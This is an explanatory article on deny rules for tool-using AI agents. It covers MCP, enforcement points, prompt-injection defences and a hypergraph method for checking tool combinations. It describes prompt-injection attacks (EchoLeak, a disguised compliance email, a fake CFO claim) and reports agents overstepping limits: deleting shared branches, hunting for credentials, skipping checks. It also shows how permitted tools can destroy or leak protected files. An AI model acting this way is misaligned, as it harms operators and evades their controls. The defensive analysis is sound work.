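# Attribute-based deny rules for AI agents, and their limits when permitted tools can be combined

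## How an AI agent uses tools and where its calls are checked

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to read files, query databases, send messages or run programs. Firms use agents for programming, office work and customer service. The person or organization that sets up an agent, called its operator, usually wants to limit what it does with those tools. One common limit is an attribute-based deny rule, which refuses a request if its tool, arguments, user or context match the attributes stated in the rule. A typical rule refuses every request to use the tool that deletes files.

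Rules like this are easy to write and need little computation to check. But an agent without the deletion tool may still be able to do the same damage with its other tools, used alone or in sequence. How far an operator can trust deny rules depends first on how an agent's requests turn into actions.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. A program around it, the host, turns some of that text into action, in a repeating cycle:

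1. The host sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. For each tool the list gives a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model replies. If the task needs a tool, the reply contains a tool call: a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The host takes the name and arguments out of the reply and runs the code that belongs to that tool.
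4. The host adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model replies again, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the application and the model, and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic's Claude models receive a tool's schema and its result, but not the code that produces the result. OpenAI documents much the same sequence for its own models.

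Step 3 matters most for security. Ordinary software, which the operator can inspect and alter, runs between the model's request and its effect (what the call changes or reveals in the world). That software can block a call no matter how the model justifies it. But a simple check can use little more than the call itself, and a tool's name and arguments can describe the effect poorly. For example, a call to a tool named `run_code` with a forty-line program as its argument could do nearly anything.

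Some tools bypass the operator's software. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and such a call has usually finished by the time the response reaches the operator's program. A check in that program is then too late to block the call, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether to enable the tool.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many hosts now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between them. A program that offers tools is called an MCP server. Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns each tool's name, description and input schema. To use a tool, the host sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. In the specification's example, the host calls `get_weather` with one argument, the location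 "New York", and the server returns a line of text with the temperature.

MCP is already in wide use. When its maintainers announced the July 2026 version, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, but the number of tools also suggests wide use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of these tools took actions.

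How MCP divides work between host, clients and servers affects where a check can work. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation to itself and enforces security policies and consent. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. If an agent reads a file through one server and sends an email through another, neither server can see the other's call, and of these three kinds of program only the host can connect the two calls.

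The July 2026 version also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now stands alone. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in later calls. A check that depends on earlier calls therefore has to keep its own record of them. For calls over HTTP, the same version put the tool's name in a header, so a gateway (a program that relays traffic between host and server) can allow or refuse a call by name without opening the message. Server authors can also have chosen arguments copied into headers, but the rest stay in the body.

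The author of an MCP tool can also add hints that mark it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or open to the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without hints is treated as potentially destructive and able to reach outside. Hints can be false, and the specification requires clients to distrust those from any server they do not trust. A rule that allows "all read-only tools" therefore relies on whoever labelled the tools to have done so correctly.

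### Enforcement points and three old principles

The enforcement point is where the software checks a call and either allows or blocks it. The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object worth protecting, with one door and a guard at the door. The guard needs a way to know who may enter, and each visitor needs a reliable way to prove their identity.

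An agent's tool calls can be checked in the host, in a gateway, in the server that runs the tool, or lower down, in the operating system or the database. Each of these places lacks some relevant information. A host can check a call against the user and the conversation, but it may not be able to tell which file a path leads to. An operating system can identify exactly which file a program opens, but it has no information about why. UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* distinguish rules on tool calls from limits that the operating system imposes on running programs, and they warn that a rule on a call does not constrain the processes the call starts.

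A person can also check tool calls. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, but Anthropic also says that people stop looking closely at what they approve. This is one reason operators want rules that software can apply without asking a person.

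Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and three of them bear directly on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. For example, an agent that summarises documents does not need to send email. The principle limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

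Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. It requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it makes remembered approvals suspect because the authority behind them may have changed. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents, arguing that the system should decide on each tool call when it is made, rather than rely on a broad credential the agent received at the start. However, one tool call may start a program that opens a hundred files, and a check on the call does not check each of those accesses.

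Fail-safe defaults, or denial by default, means that the system refuses everything except what someone has expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this because a user who is refused by mistake soon complains, while access that an operator forgot to forbid works, and in normal use nobody notices. They argued against putting a list of deny rules on top of a general permission. They saw a violation of their principles as a symptom of potential trouble that called for a careful review of the design, and did not treat the principles as absolute.

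The same paper explains why such a review is hard. Preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it "one must demonstrate that every possible threat has been anticipated". This is especially hard for an operator with an agent, because the operator usually wants to prevent an outcome, whatever calls lead to it, while the rules apply to one call at a time.

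### Two reasons an agent heads for a forbidden outcome

Often the agent is simply doing its job by whatever works. Anthropic's examples, adapted from an internal incident log, involve no attacker. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server as well. Another agent met a login error and began to search the machine for other credentials. A third had a deployment fail a preliminary check, and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic separates such overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what a command will affect. For someone writing rules the two belong together, since in both the agent is trying to complete the user's task and nobody is steering it towards harm. (Anthropic also lists a model that pursues a goal of its own, which it said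 it did not then see in practice.)

The agent loop makes this behaviour more likely after a refusal. MCP's designers intend tool errors to go back to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and retry, which is sensible for errors such as a badly formatted date. Claude Code's automatic mode handles refusals similarly. When a call is blocked, the model receives a tool result with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually finds a safer approach on its own or asks for permission. This allows work to continue after a mistaken refusal. But the loop itself can't always distinguish another way to reach the user's goal from another way to produce the refused effect, so the model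 or a further check has to make that judgement.

The other reason is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in data the agent reads as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens it to social engineering, which manipulates people into giving away secrets or access. Prompt injection works because the model takes in everything as one stream. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens", the units in which a model processes text. The slides cite EchoLeak, a real case in which a single email caused Microsoft's Copilot assistant to send out files.

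Injected text need not look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine note about a company restructuring, asks for an employee's name and address, and claims that the assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a "compliance validation system". Filters that look for obviously malicious text miss such messages. In testing, the email worked half the time, but that rate comes from one email and one user request, so it tells little about attacks in general. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI concludes that designers should limit what a manipulated agent can do and not count on catching every manipulation.

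OpenAI borrows the distinction between sources and sinks from older security work. A source is a place where data enters the agent's work, such as a web page or an incoming document. A sink is a place where data leaves or causes an effect, such as an outgoing message. An attacker needs a source to influence the agent and a sink that does harm in the wrong context. One tool can serve as either. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email inbox, which an agent needs authority to read but which may also contain hostile instructions.

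Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, makes the same distinction between accidental damage and prompt injection, and worries more about injection, with good reason. An overeager agent tries whatever is available and may stop when a refusal includes an explanation. An attacker can study the rules in advance and write text that steers the agent toward actions they don't cover, so a rule that catches most accidents can still be far too weak against an attack. As Anthropic notes, blocking the harmful call works in both cases, and the enforcement point does not have to determine why the agent made it.

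### An office agent with nine tools

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A firm gives an employee in its accounts department an agent that works in a shared folder. The folder holds `ledger.csv`, the firm's only copy of its accounts, and `salaries.csv`, which lists what each member of staff earns. The employee may see both files. The agent has nine tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
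|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | path | Returns the contents of a file |
| `write_file` | path, text | Creates a file, or replaces the contents of an existing one |
| `move_file` | old path, new path | Moves or renames a file, replacing any file already at the new path |
| `delete_file` | path | Removes a file |
| `run_code` | program | Runs a program with the agent's access to files and network |
| `summarize` | text | Returns a shorter version of a text |
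| `show_user` | text | Displays a text to the employee |
| `fetch_url` | web address | Requests a web address and returns the page |
| `send_email` | recipient, subject, body | Sends an email to any address |

The operator wants to prevent two outcomes: the firm losing the contents of `ledger.csv` (outcome A), and figures from `salaries.csv` reaching someone outside the firm (outcome B). Security specialists in Saltzer and Schroeder's day would have classed A as an unauthorised modification that also denies the firm the use of its accounts, and B as an unauthorised release of information.

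Either reason could lead to either outcome. If the employee asks the agent to tidy the folder and free some space, the agent might judge an old-looking ledger to be clutter. A supplier's invoice saved in the same folder might contain a request for staff costs "for verification". The agent's legitimate work includes updating the ledger every week, answering the employee's questions about pay, looking up exchange rates on the web and writing to suppliers and auditors outside the firm.

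The operator first blocks the two tools that look most dangerous, `delete_file` and `run_code`. The host checks every tool call before it runs, refuses calls to either tool, and allows all others. Suppose the check has no faults and neither tool ever runs. Can outcome A or B still occur? If so, what would the operator have to add to prevent it while still letting the agent do its work?

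## How attribute-based deny rules decide, and what they stop

Blocking `delete_file` and `run_code` is a simple use of attribute-based access control, which predates AI agents. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, defined it for NIST, the US standards institute. Software receives a request, gathers facts about it and compares them with written rules. Each fact is an attribute, a name with a value, such as `department = accounts`. The attributes describe four things:

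| What the attribute describes | Definition | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The person or program making the request | The employee, their department, the agent |
| Object | The thing that needs protection | `ledger.csv`, its folder, its owner |
| Operation | What the subject wants to do to the object | The tool, such as `delete_file` |
| Environment | Circumstances independent of subject and object | The time, the current threat level |

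Tool calls fit this scheme a little awkwardly because the object is usually somewhere in the arguments. A path identifies a file fairly directly, but a program passed to `run_code` may not.

Older methods use the same idea with fewer attributes. An access control list checks only who is asking, and role-based control checks only the person's role. With more attributes, one rule can cover many cases. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hospital rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records. A new nurse with the right job title and department gets access without anyone editing the rule.

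This convenience is also a drawback for agents, because a decision can change without anyone editing the rules, for instance when a server's author changes a tool's read-only hint. Hu and colleagues suggest recording how much confidence each attribute deserves, based on details such as who supplied it and how recently someone checked it.

### One call through the rules

A deny rule is a predicate, a function that takes a call together with its context and returns true or false. If *c* is the call with its context and *d₁* to *dₙ* are the rules, then:

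refuse(*c*) = *d₁*(*c*) or *d₂*(*c*) or … or *dₙ*(*c*)

The call goes ahead only if every predicate is false. Suppose the office operator adds a third rule to the two existing blocks, so that *d₁* is true for `delete_file`, *d₂* is true for `run_code`, and *d₃* is true for `send_email` outside working hours. At 9:40 in the evening the agent tries to email the firm's auditor:

1. The host takes the tool's name, the recipient, the subject and the body from the model's reply.
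2. It adds facts that the model did not supply: the employee's identity from the login and the time from its own clock.
3. It evaluates the rules. *d₁* and *d₂* are false, and *d₃* is true.
4. It leaves the email unsent, returns a refusal to the model and records which rule matched.

At ten the next morning, all three predicates are false for the same call, so the email goes out. Because *d₃* does not depend on the body of the email, the rule allows any text during the day, and at night it stops even a harmless note.

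With this formula, the order of the rules does not matter, and a new deny rule can only add refusals. Two calls with identical attributes always get the same answer. Designers must separately choose how to handle a rule that the software cannot evaluate. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* refuses the request if a deny rule produces an error. This is the safer choice, because skipping the rule could allow a request it would have blocked. Redpanda warns that saved changes take time to reach the enforcement points, so a new rule may not apply immediately.

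### Deny lists and allow lists

When no rule matches a call, a deny list permits it and an allow list refuses it. This difference matters most when a new tool appears. Suppose the supplier of the office agent's file tools adds `share_file`, which creates a public link to a file. Under the operator's deny list, the agent can use it immediately because no rule matches it. Under an allow list of the seven approved tools, the host refuses calls to `share_file` until the operator adds it to the list.

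An agent's tools can change without the operator doing anything, because an MCP host gets its list of tools from the server. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warned that an agent's behaviour can change significantly when the operator or the server's provider adds tools.

A rule written as "deny" can work as an allow list. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* includes a deny rule with the condition `!(resource.service == 'SERVICE_NAME')`. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule blocks MCP calls to every service except the named one. Because it lists services rather than tools, it doesn't block a new tool within the approved service. An allow list protects against new tools only if it names tools individually, or if someone vets the category it relies on.

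Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* gives an example of the strict form, in which an agent has a search tool and a deletion tool but the policy permits only search. The software refuses the deletion call even though no rule mentions deletion. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a system that also refuses by default but gives new customers an initial "Allow all" rule so that their agents work immediately. The default refusal has no effect until the customer edits or removes that rule.

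That starting rule shows why deny lists remain popular. An allow list interrupts legitimate work from the first day, and someone has to maintain it. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying access by default still supports using an allow list. The extra work is small for an agent with nine tools but considerable for one with hundreds, and operators of the larger system will be tempted to approve whole categories.

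### Rules in current systems

Google Cloud's deny policies can use four attributes of an MCP call: the tool's name, the service it belongs to, the identifier of the client application, and whether the tool only reads data. One sample policy refuses every tool that is not marked read-only, including tools with no mark at all, because its condition defaults to "false" when the mark is missing. None of the four attributes describes the call's arguments. A rule using these attributes can therefore block a deletion tool, but cannot block it for only one table. The caller also needs the ordinary permission for the underlying resource, and that check can make finer distinctions. The policies do not cover servers outside Google Cloud.

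Other systems can match arguments. Glean's *Agent access policies* gives an example of a rule that blocks Slack messages to the channels "all" and "general", even if the employee using the agent is allowed to post there. The operator thus gives the agent less authority than its user has.

Microsoft's *Tool access policies* covers Azure SRE Agent, an agent for operating cloud systems. The agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then rules that require a person's approval. If no rule matches, default settings apply, and for many tools these let the call run. Only an administrator can write deny rules. Other users can add allow rules for a single conversation, but these cannot override a deny rule.

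A deny rule's coverage depends on the surrounding system, as Microsoft's documentation shows. The pattern `bash(az * delete *)` blocks matching deletion commands in the shell tools and the command-line tools for Azure and Kubernetes, but Python scripts need a separate pattern. Only administrators can install hooks, which are scripts or model-based judges that run before the policy. If a hook returns "allow", the call runs even though a global deny rule matches. Microsoft logs every override, but anyone auditing the deny rules has to read the hooks too.

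*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Fudan University that separates deciding whether to allow a tool call from enforcing that decision. A small client sits between an agent and its tools and sends each call to a central server. The server checks the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments and the target address against its policies, and returns one of three decisions: allow, deny or review by a person. Policies can also refer to earlier calls. One server can manage many agents and show an auditor which rules matched each call. A developer needs to change only about ten lines of code, but the checks apply only to tools that the developer has routed through the client. The paper compares AgentGuard's features with those of other systems but reports no test of how many attacks or accidents it prevents.

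### Attributes that a model infers

Rules based on fixed attributes work poorly when whether a call is good or bad depends on what the user wanted. Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, and among the transactions the agent finds a note that Eve wrote in Alice's name, telling it to send the money to Eve. Both transfers use the same tool, so a rule on tool names would allow or block both. A rule on recipients would need a list of everyone Alice might legitimately pay.

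Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use this example to introduce a mixed design. For every proposed call, a language model fills in five attributes:

| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | true, false |
| How clear is the user's goal? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| How risky is the action? | high, low |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned |
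| Does the request justify the arguments? | aligned, misaligned |

The system then checks these values against a fixed, ordered list of rules, and the first matching rule decides the verdict. For the transfer to Eve, the model should assign the values true, clear, high, direct and misaligned. The fourth rule denies every call with misaligned arguments, so it blocks the payment. The transfer to Bob differs only in the last value, and the eighth rule allows it. The five attributes have 96 possible combinations of values, and the published rules allow only 8 of them. An auditor could read the whole policy in a few minutes.

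Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 prompt injection cases from two collections of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With the model Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieved their aim) fell from 26.49% without a defence to zero with MetaPermit, while the share of user tasks completed fell from 62.37% to 50.13%. With MiniMax-M2.7, the attack success rate fell from 2.85% to 0.08%, and an audit found that none of the attacks still counted as successful had led to a tool call. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1.50% of attacks still succeeded.

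The average doesn't show which tasks lost the most work. Qwen3-235B completed 69.11% of AgentDyn's open-ended GitHub tasks without a defence and 19.22% with MetaPermit. On the shopping tasks, it completed 45.11% and 9.33% respectively. These tasks include third-party instructions that the agent may need to follow, and the model seems to distinguish them poorly from attacks. An operator with similar work would see far fewer tasks completed with MetaPermit.

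Inference also makes the verdicts less predictable, because the inferred attributes vary even though the rules always return the same answer for the same attributes. When Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 queries 20 times, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for only 21 queries (42%), compared with 16 (32%) for a model asked directly to permit or deny.

The model can also infer the attributes wrongly. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving it 95 malicious calls, along with injected text that revealed the rules and told it which values to give. The rules blocked all 95 calls, although the injected text lowered the risk value in 16.8% of them. Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved content cannot influence the first two attributes, because these depend only on the user's request. In their setup, however, one model infers all five attributes from a prompt that also contains the tool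 results, and in this test the first two changed to favourable values in 2.1% and 1.1% of calls. Ordinary variation between runs may explain those changes, but the two attributes are not as separate from retrieved content as their definition suggests. Ma and colleagues do not formally guarantee that the inferred values are correct.

### Written instructions and hidden tools

An operator can tell the model which tools it may use, or enforce those rules in code. Apache Magpie, an open-source project with guards for coding agents, puts them in code because the model reads a written rule at the start and has to keep it in mind through dozens of tool calls, while also reading text that may persuade it to break the rule.

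Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how reliably written rules stop an agent from using forbidden tools. He built a registry of 507 MCP tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each by domain, such as payments or analytics. His 200 tasks tempted an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and some began with a harmless request. The model saw 71 to 182 tools at a time.

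Each of three models did every task under three conditions. In the first it saw the tools of both domains without guidance. In the second it saw the same tools, and the prompt listed the authorised ones by name and forbade the rest. In the third a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools, removed the unauthorised tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool:

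| Model | No guidance | Allow list in the prompt | Tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, a supposed chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and the model chose the refund tool. In tasks of this type, it chose an unauthorised tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the written list.

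These rates come from three small models, and larger ones might follow the list better. More importantly, Uppala made the models call a tool on every task, so they could not decline. In a separate test he let them decline and gave them 100 requests that the authorised tools could not satisfy. With the written list, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The two tests used different requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the main test probably overstates how often Haiku would break the list in practice. The results still give an operator little reason to rely on instructions alone, since Llama followed the list most often in the forced test but declined least often in the other.

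Unlike the other figures, the zero in the last column follows from how the proxy works and would hold for any model. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, looks up which tags that role may use, and returns only tools with those tags. If the model names a hidden tool anyway, because it guessed the name or read it in injected text, the proxy checks the call again and refuses it. A message claiming to come from the chief financial officer changes nothing, because the proxy does not use the message to decide. The guarantee depends on correct tags, a secure signing key and a trustworthy registry. Uppala also excludes the case where an agent passes work to another agent with wider permissions.

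Even when all of that holds, the zero counts only calls to unauthorised tools, not effects. Under the proxy the models still had to call a permitted tool on all 200 tasks, and the study did not measure what those calls would have changed or revealed. Similarly, if the office operator hid `delete_file` and `run_code`, there would be no successful calls to those two tools, even if the firm lost its ledger some other way.

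### What deny rules do well

If the attributes stay the same, a deny rule gives the same result no matter how the model explains its request or how persuasive an injected text is. Replacing the model does not weaken the rule. An operator can test the rule on sample calls beforehand and, after an incident, check the log to see which rule matched. Both are much harder with a prohibition in a prompt, where the operator can estimate compliance only by running the model many times.

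The checks also add little delay. Uppala's proxy took a median of about 1.5 milliseconds to produce a filtered tool list, while a model typically takes between half a second and thirty seconds to respond. He measured this on one machine without network delays, so a large deployment would be slower, but even a tenfold increase would be small beside the model's response time. MetaPermit is slower on calls it has not already evaluated, because they require another model response. Uppala also estimates that putting an allow list for 500 tools in the prompt, rather than enforcing it in a proxy, would take about 25,000 tokens in every request.

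Deny rules are most useful against accidents. In Anthropic's example of the agent that deleted branches on a shared server, a rule against remote deletion would have stopped the command, whatever the model's reasons for issuing it. A rule against `delete_file` would likewise stop the office agent that mistakes the ledger for clutter, since that is the obvious way to remove a file, and the refusal would give the agent a reason to ask the employee. A rule that covers the obvious call may therefore prevent most accidental damage, though not an attack by someone who has studied the rules.

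## Why an effect stays reachable after its tool is blocked

The office agent can still destroy the ledger when `delete_file` and `run_code` are blocked. It can empty the file with one call to `write_file`, giving the path `ledger.csv` and no text, or use one call to `move_file` to replace it with another file. It can also leak the salaries by reading `salaries.csv` with `read_file` and putting the figures in an email or in a web address that it requests with `fetch_url`. None of these calls matches either deny rule, so both rules are working correctly when they let the calls through.

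The two outcomes stay reachable for different reasons. The agent can overwrite the ledger through substitution, using another permitted tool that has the same effect as the blocked one. Emailing the salaries takes a combination of permitted calls that together produce a forbidden outcome. Better rules on individual calls can prevent substitution, but sometimes no set of such rules can prevent a combination without also blocking useful work.

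### Which tools have to go

To choose which tools to deny, an operator has to know every way to the outcome. Call a set of tools sufficient for an outcome if an agent with only those tools could bring it about by some series of calls. A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when it loses any one tool. Then the following holds:

*Denying a set of tools prevents an outcome exactly when the denied set contains at least one tool from every minimal sufficient set.*

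The proof assumes that having an extra tool never prevents an outcome, since the agent can leave it unused. If the denied tools include none of the tools in some minimal sufficient set, the agent still has that whole set and can bring about the outcome. Now suppose the denied tools include at least one from every minimal sufficient set, but the remaining tools are still sufficient. We can remove unneeded tools from the remainder one at a time until removing any other would make it insufficient. The result is a minimal sufficient set with no denied tools, which contradicts the supposition.

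A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (Gainer-Dewar and Vera-Licona, 2016) surveys the uses of hitting sets, from finding faulty machine parts to choosing drug combinations. One of its biological examples closely resembles the operator's problem. To block a reaction in a cell, Klamt and Gilles listed the minimal pathways that involve it, then looked for sets of reactions whose removal breaks every pathway.

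For the office agent the sets are short enough to list by hand:

| Outcome | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal sets to deny |
|---|---|---|
| A: the firm loses the ledger | {`delete_file`}, {`write_file`}, {`move_file`}, {`run_code`} | {`delete_file`, `write_file`, `move_file`, `run_code`} |
| B: salaries reach an outsider | {`read_file`, `send_email`}, {`read_file`, `fetch_url`}, {`run_code`} | {`read_file`, `run_code`} or {`send_email`, `fetch_url`, `run_code`} |

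For outcome A, each set has only one tool, so the operator must deny all four tools. For outcome B, the operator must deny `run_code`, because a program can read the salaries and send them out by itself. The operator must also deny either `read_file` or both of the tools that send data out. Both deny sets for B are minimal, since allowing any tool in either set would make B reachable again, but the set with two tools is the smallest.

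The table is correct only if its assumptions hold. For example, if the employee pastes a salary into the conversation, the agent can leak it with `send_email` alone. Denying {`read_file`, `run_code`} then no longer prevents the leak, but the larger deny set still does.

### The price in lost work

Preventing both outcomes takes five denied tools (the four for A, plus `read_file`) or six (the four for A, plus `send_email` and `fetch_url`). The agent's four regular jobs fare as follows:

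| Job | Five tools denied | Six tools denied |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the ledger every week | Lost | Lost |
| Answering questions about pay | Lost | Kept |
| Looking up exchange rates | Kept | Lost |
| Writing to suppliers and auditors | Kept | Lost |

The smaller deny set lets the agent keep doing more jobs here, but a firm that bought the agent mainly to answer questions about pay would choose the larger one, so counting the denied tools is a poor way to choose. Vera-Licona and her co-workers faced the same problem with cell signalling and scored each hitting set partly by its side effects on the rest of the cell. An operator could likewise score each deny set by the work it stops.

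With hundreds of tools, nobody can work out by eye which ones to deny. Finding one minimal deny set is still easy if the operator has the list of sufficient sets. The operator denies every tool, then restores them one at a time, skipping any that would complete a sufficient set. But *Efficient Algorithms for Dualizing Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2011) points out that finding all minimal hitting sets, which here are the minimal deny sets, is much harder, and that their number can grow exponentially. For example, if twenty tools form ten separate pairs and each pair is sufficient for the outcome, there are 1,024 minimal deny sets, each containing one tool from every pair.

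Computer scientists measure the time against the combined size of the question and the answer, because a long answer takes long to write out. Even by that measure, the time taken by the best known general method grows faster than any polynomial. Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa argue in a 2026 preprint, *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization*, that no polynomial method exists, assuming that a standard logic problem called 3SAT takes exponential time. This is a limited obstacle for an operator, who needs only one acceptable deny set but can't be sure of having found the best one.

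### Adding conditions on arguments

Denying whole tools is crude, and most of the systems already described can also match arguments. For outcome A, conditions on arguments recover nearly all the lost work:

| Tool | Refuse the call if |
|---|---|
| `delete_file` | The path leads to the ledger |
| `move_file` | Either path leads to the ledger |
| `write_file` | The path leads to the ledger, and the new text does not begin with the ledger's current contents |
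| `run_code` | Always |

The condition on `move_file` has to cover both the old path and the new one. If it covered only the new path, the agent could rename the ledger to `old.csv` and overwrite `old.csv` with its next call, and neither call would match a rule. The exception for `write_file` allows the weekly update as long as it only adds entries. The employee would have to make any corrections to earlier entries. The enforcement point has to read the ledger when it checks a call, and it has to compare the files themselves rather than their paths, because one file can have several paths.

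The operator still has to deny `run_code`, whose only argument is a program. But the agent can now write, move and delete every file except the accounts, which it cannot destroy.

For outcome B, a condition on `fetch_url` helps in the same way. The agent needs the web only for exchange rates, so the operator can permit one fixed address and refuse all others. Because that address never changes, the agent can't put salary figures in it. That leaves the route through `read_file` and `send_email`, where every condition on a single call also blocks important work. The agent can't answer questions about pay if the operator forbids reading or moving `salaries.csv`, or write to suppliers if the operator forbids recipients outside the firm.

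A condition on an email's text can't always block a leak without also blocking ordinary work. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent reads a supplier's invoice for 4,200 and emails the supplier, "The figure is 4,200." On Wednesday, a hidden instruction in another of the supplier's documents makes the agent read `salaries.csv`, where someone earns 4,200 a month, and send the same sentence to the same address. The two emails have identical attributes apart from the date, so a rule that checks each call separately must permit both or refuse both. The call to read the salary file also has the same attributes whether an employee or an attacker prompted it, so rules that let the agent read that file and email suppliers for ordinary work also permit the leak.

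A filter that searches outgoing emails for figures from the salary file would still catch an agent that carelessly copies whole rows. But it would also block Tuesday's harmless email, and it would miss figures that the model had rounded or written as words.

The enforcement point can check whether a write would destroy the ledger by examining the call and the current state of the file. But whether an email leaks a salary depends on the text's provenance, the record of which sources it was derived from, and an email's body has no attribute for that. To use provenance in a rule, the operator needs software that records earlier calls or tracks data from one call to the next.

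### Computing what a set of tools can reach

In a system with many tools, the sufficient sets themselves are hard to find. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a method for checking a given set of tools without listing them. He represents everything an agent has or can do as a node and connects the nodes with rules of the form "if the agent has all of these, it can also get that". Such a rule is a hyperarc, and the nodes and hyperarcs together form a directed hypergraph. An arrow in an ordinary graph starts at one node, while a hyperarc can require several at once. (Spera calls the nodes capabilities, but in access control that word has an older and quite different meaning.)

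Four hyperarcs describe outcome B:

- `read_file` → salary figures in hand
- salary figures in hand + `send_email` → figures outside the firm
- salary figures in hand + `fetch_url` → figures outside the firm
- `run_code` → figures outside the firm

The closure of a set of tools is everything the agent can get by applying these rules until they yield nothing new. Spera's algorithm computes it with counters:

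1. Give each hyperarc a counter equal to the number of nodes it requires.
2. Mark the permitted tools as reached and put them on a worklist.
3. Take a node off the worklist and subtract one from the counter of every hyperarc that requires it.
4. When a counter falls to zero, mark that hyperarc's results as reached and add any new ones to the worklist.
5. Stop when the worklist is empty. The permitted tools are safe if the reached nodes include no forbidden one.

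The operator's original rules leave seven tools. `read_file` lowers the first counter to zero, so the agent gets the salary figures. `send_email` lowers the second counter from two to one, and the salary figures lower it to zero. The figures are now outside the firm, so the check fails. If the operator also denies `read_file`, the counters of the second and third hyperarcs stop at one, the fourth counter does not change, and the closure contains only the six remaining tools.

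For *n* nodes and *m* hyperarcs that each require at most *k* nodes, the algorithm's running time grows at most in proportion to *n* + *mk*. With a thousand nodes and five thousand hyperarcs of three requirements each, that sum is 16,000, which is trivial for a computer, so an operator could rerun the check whenever a server adds a tool. The harder part is writing the hyperarcs, because the check will pass an unsafe set of tools if someone forgot the hyperarc that makes it unsafe.

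Spera's main theorem is that the safe sets are not closed under union, so two safe sets can be unsafe together. His proof needs only three nodes and one hyperarc. In the office example, an agent with only `read_file` cannot leak the salaries, and neither can an agent with only `send_email`. One agent with both tools can, and so can two agents that pass each other messages. If every hyperarc required just one node, two sets could reach nothing together that one of them could not already reach alone. An operator could therefore vet tools one at a time if tools could only substitute for each other. If even one combination is possible, vetting tools individually is unsound, and so is approving each MCP server separately.

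The phenomenon is old, as Spera concedes. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules of the form "if *a* and *b*, then *c*" behave this way, and security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. He claims that the precise formulation for AI agents and the results he builds on it are new. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), he shows that his hypergraphs are equivalent to a simple part of Datalog, a rule language for databases. Database methods for updating results after a small change can therefore be used when the list of tools changes.

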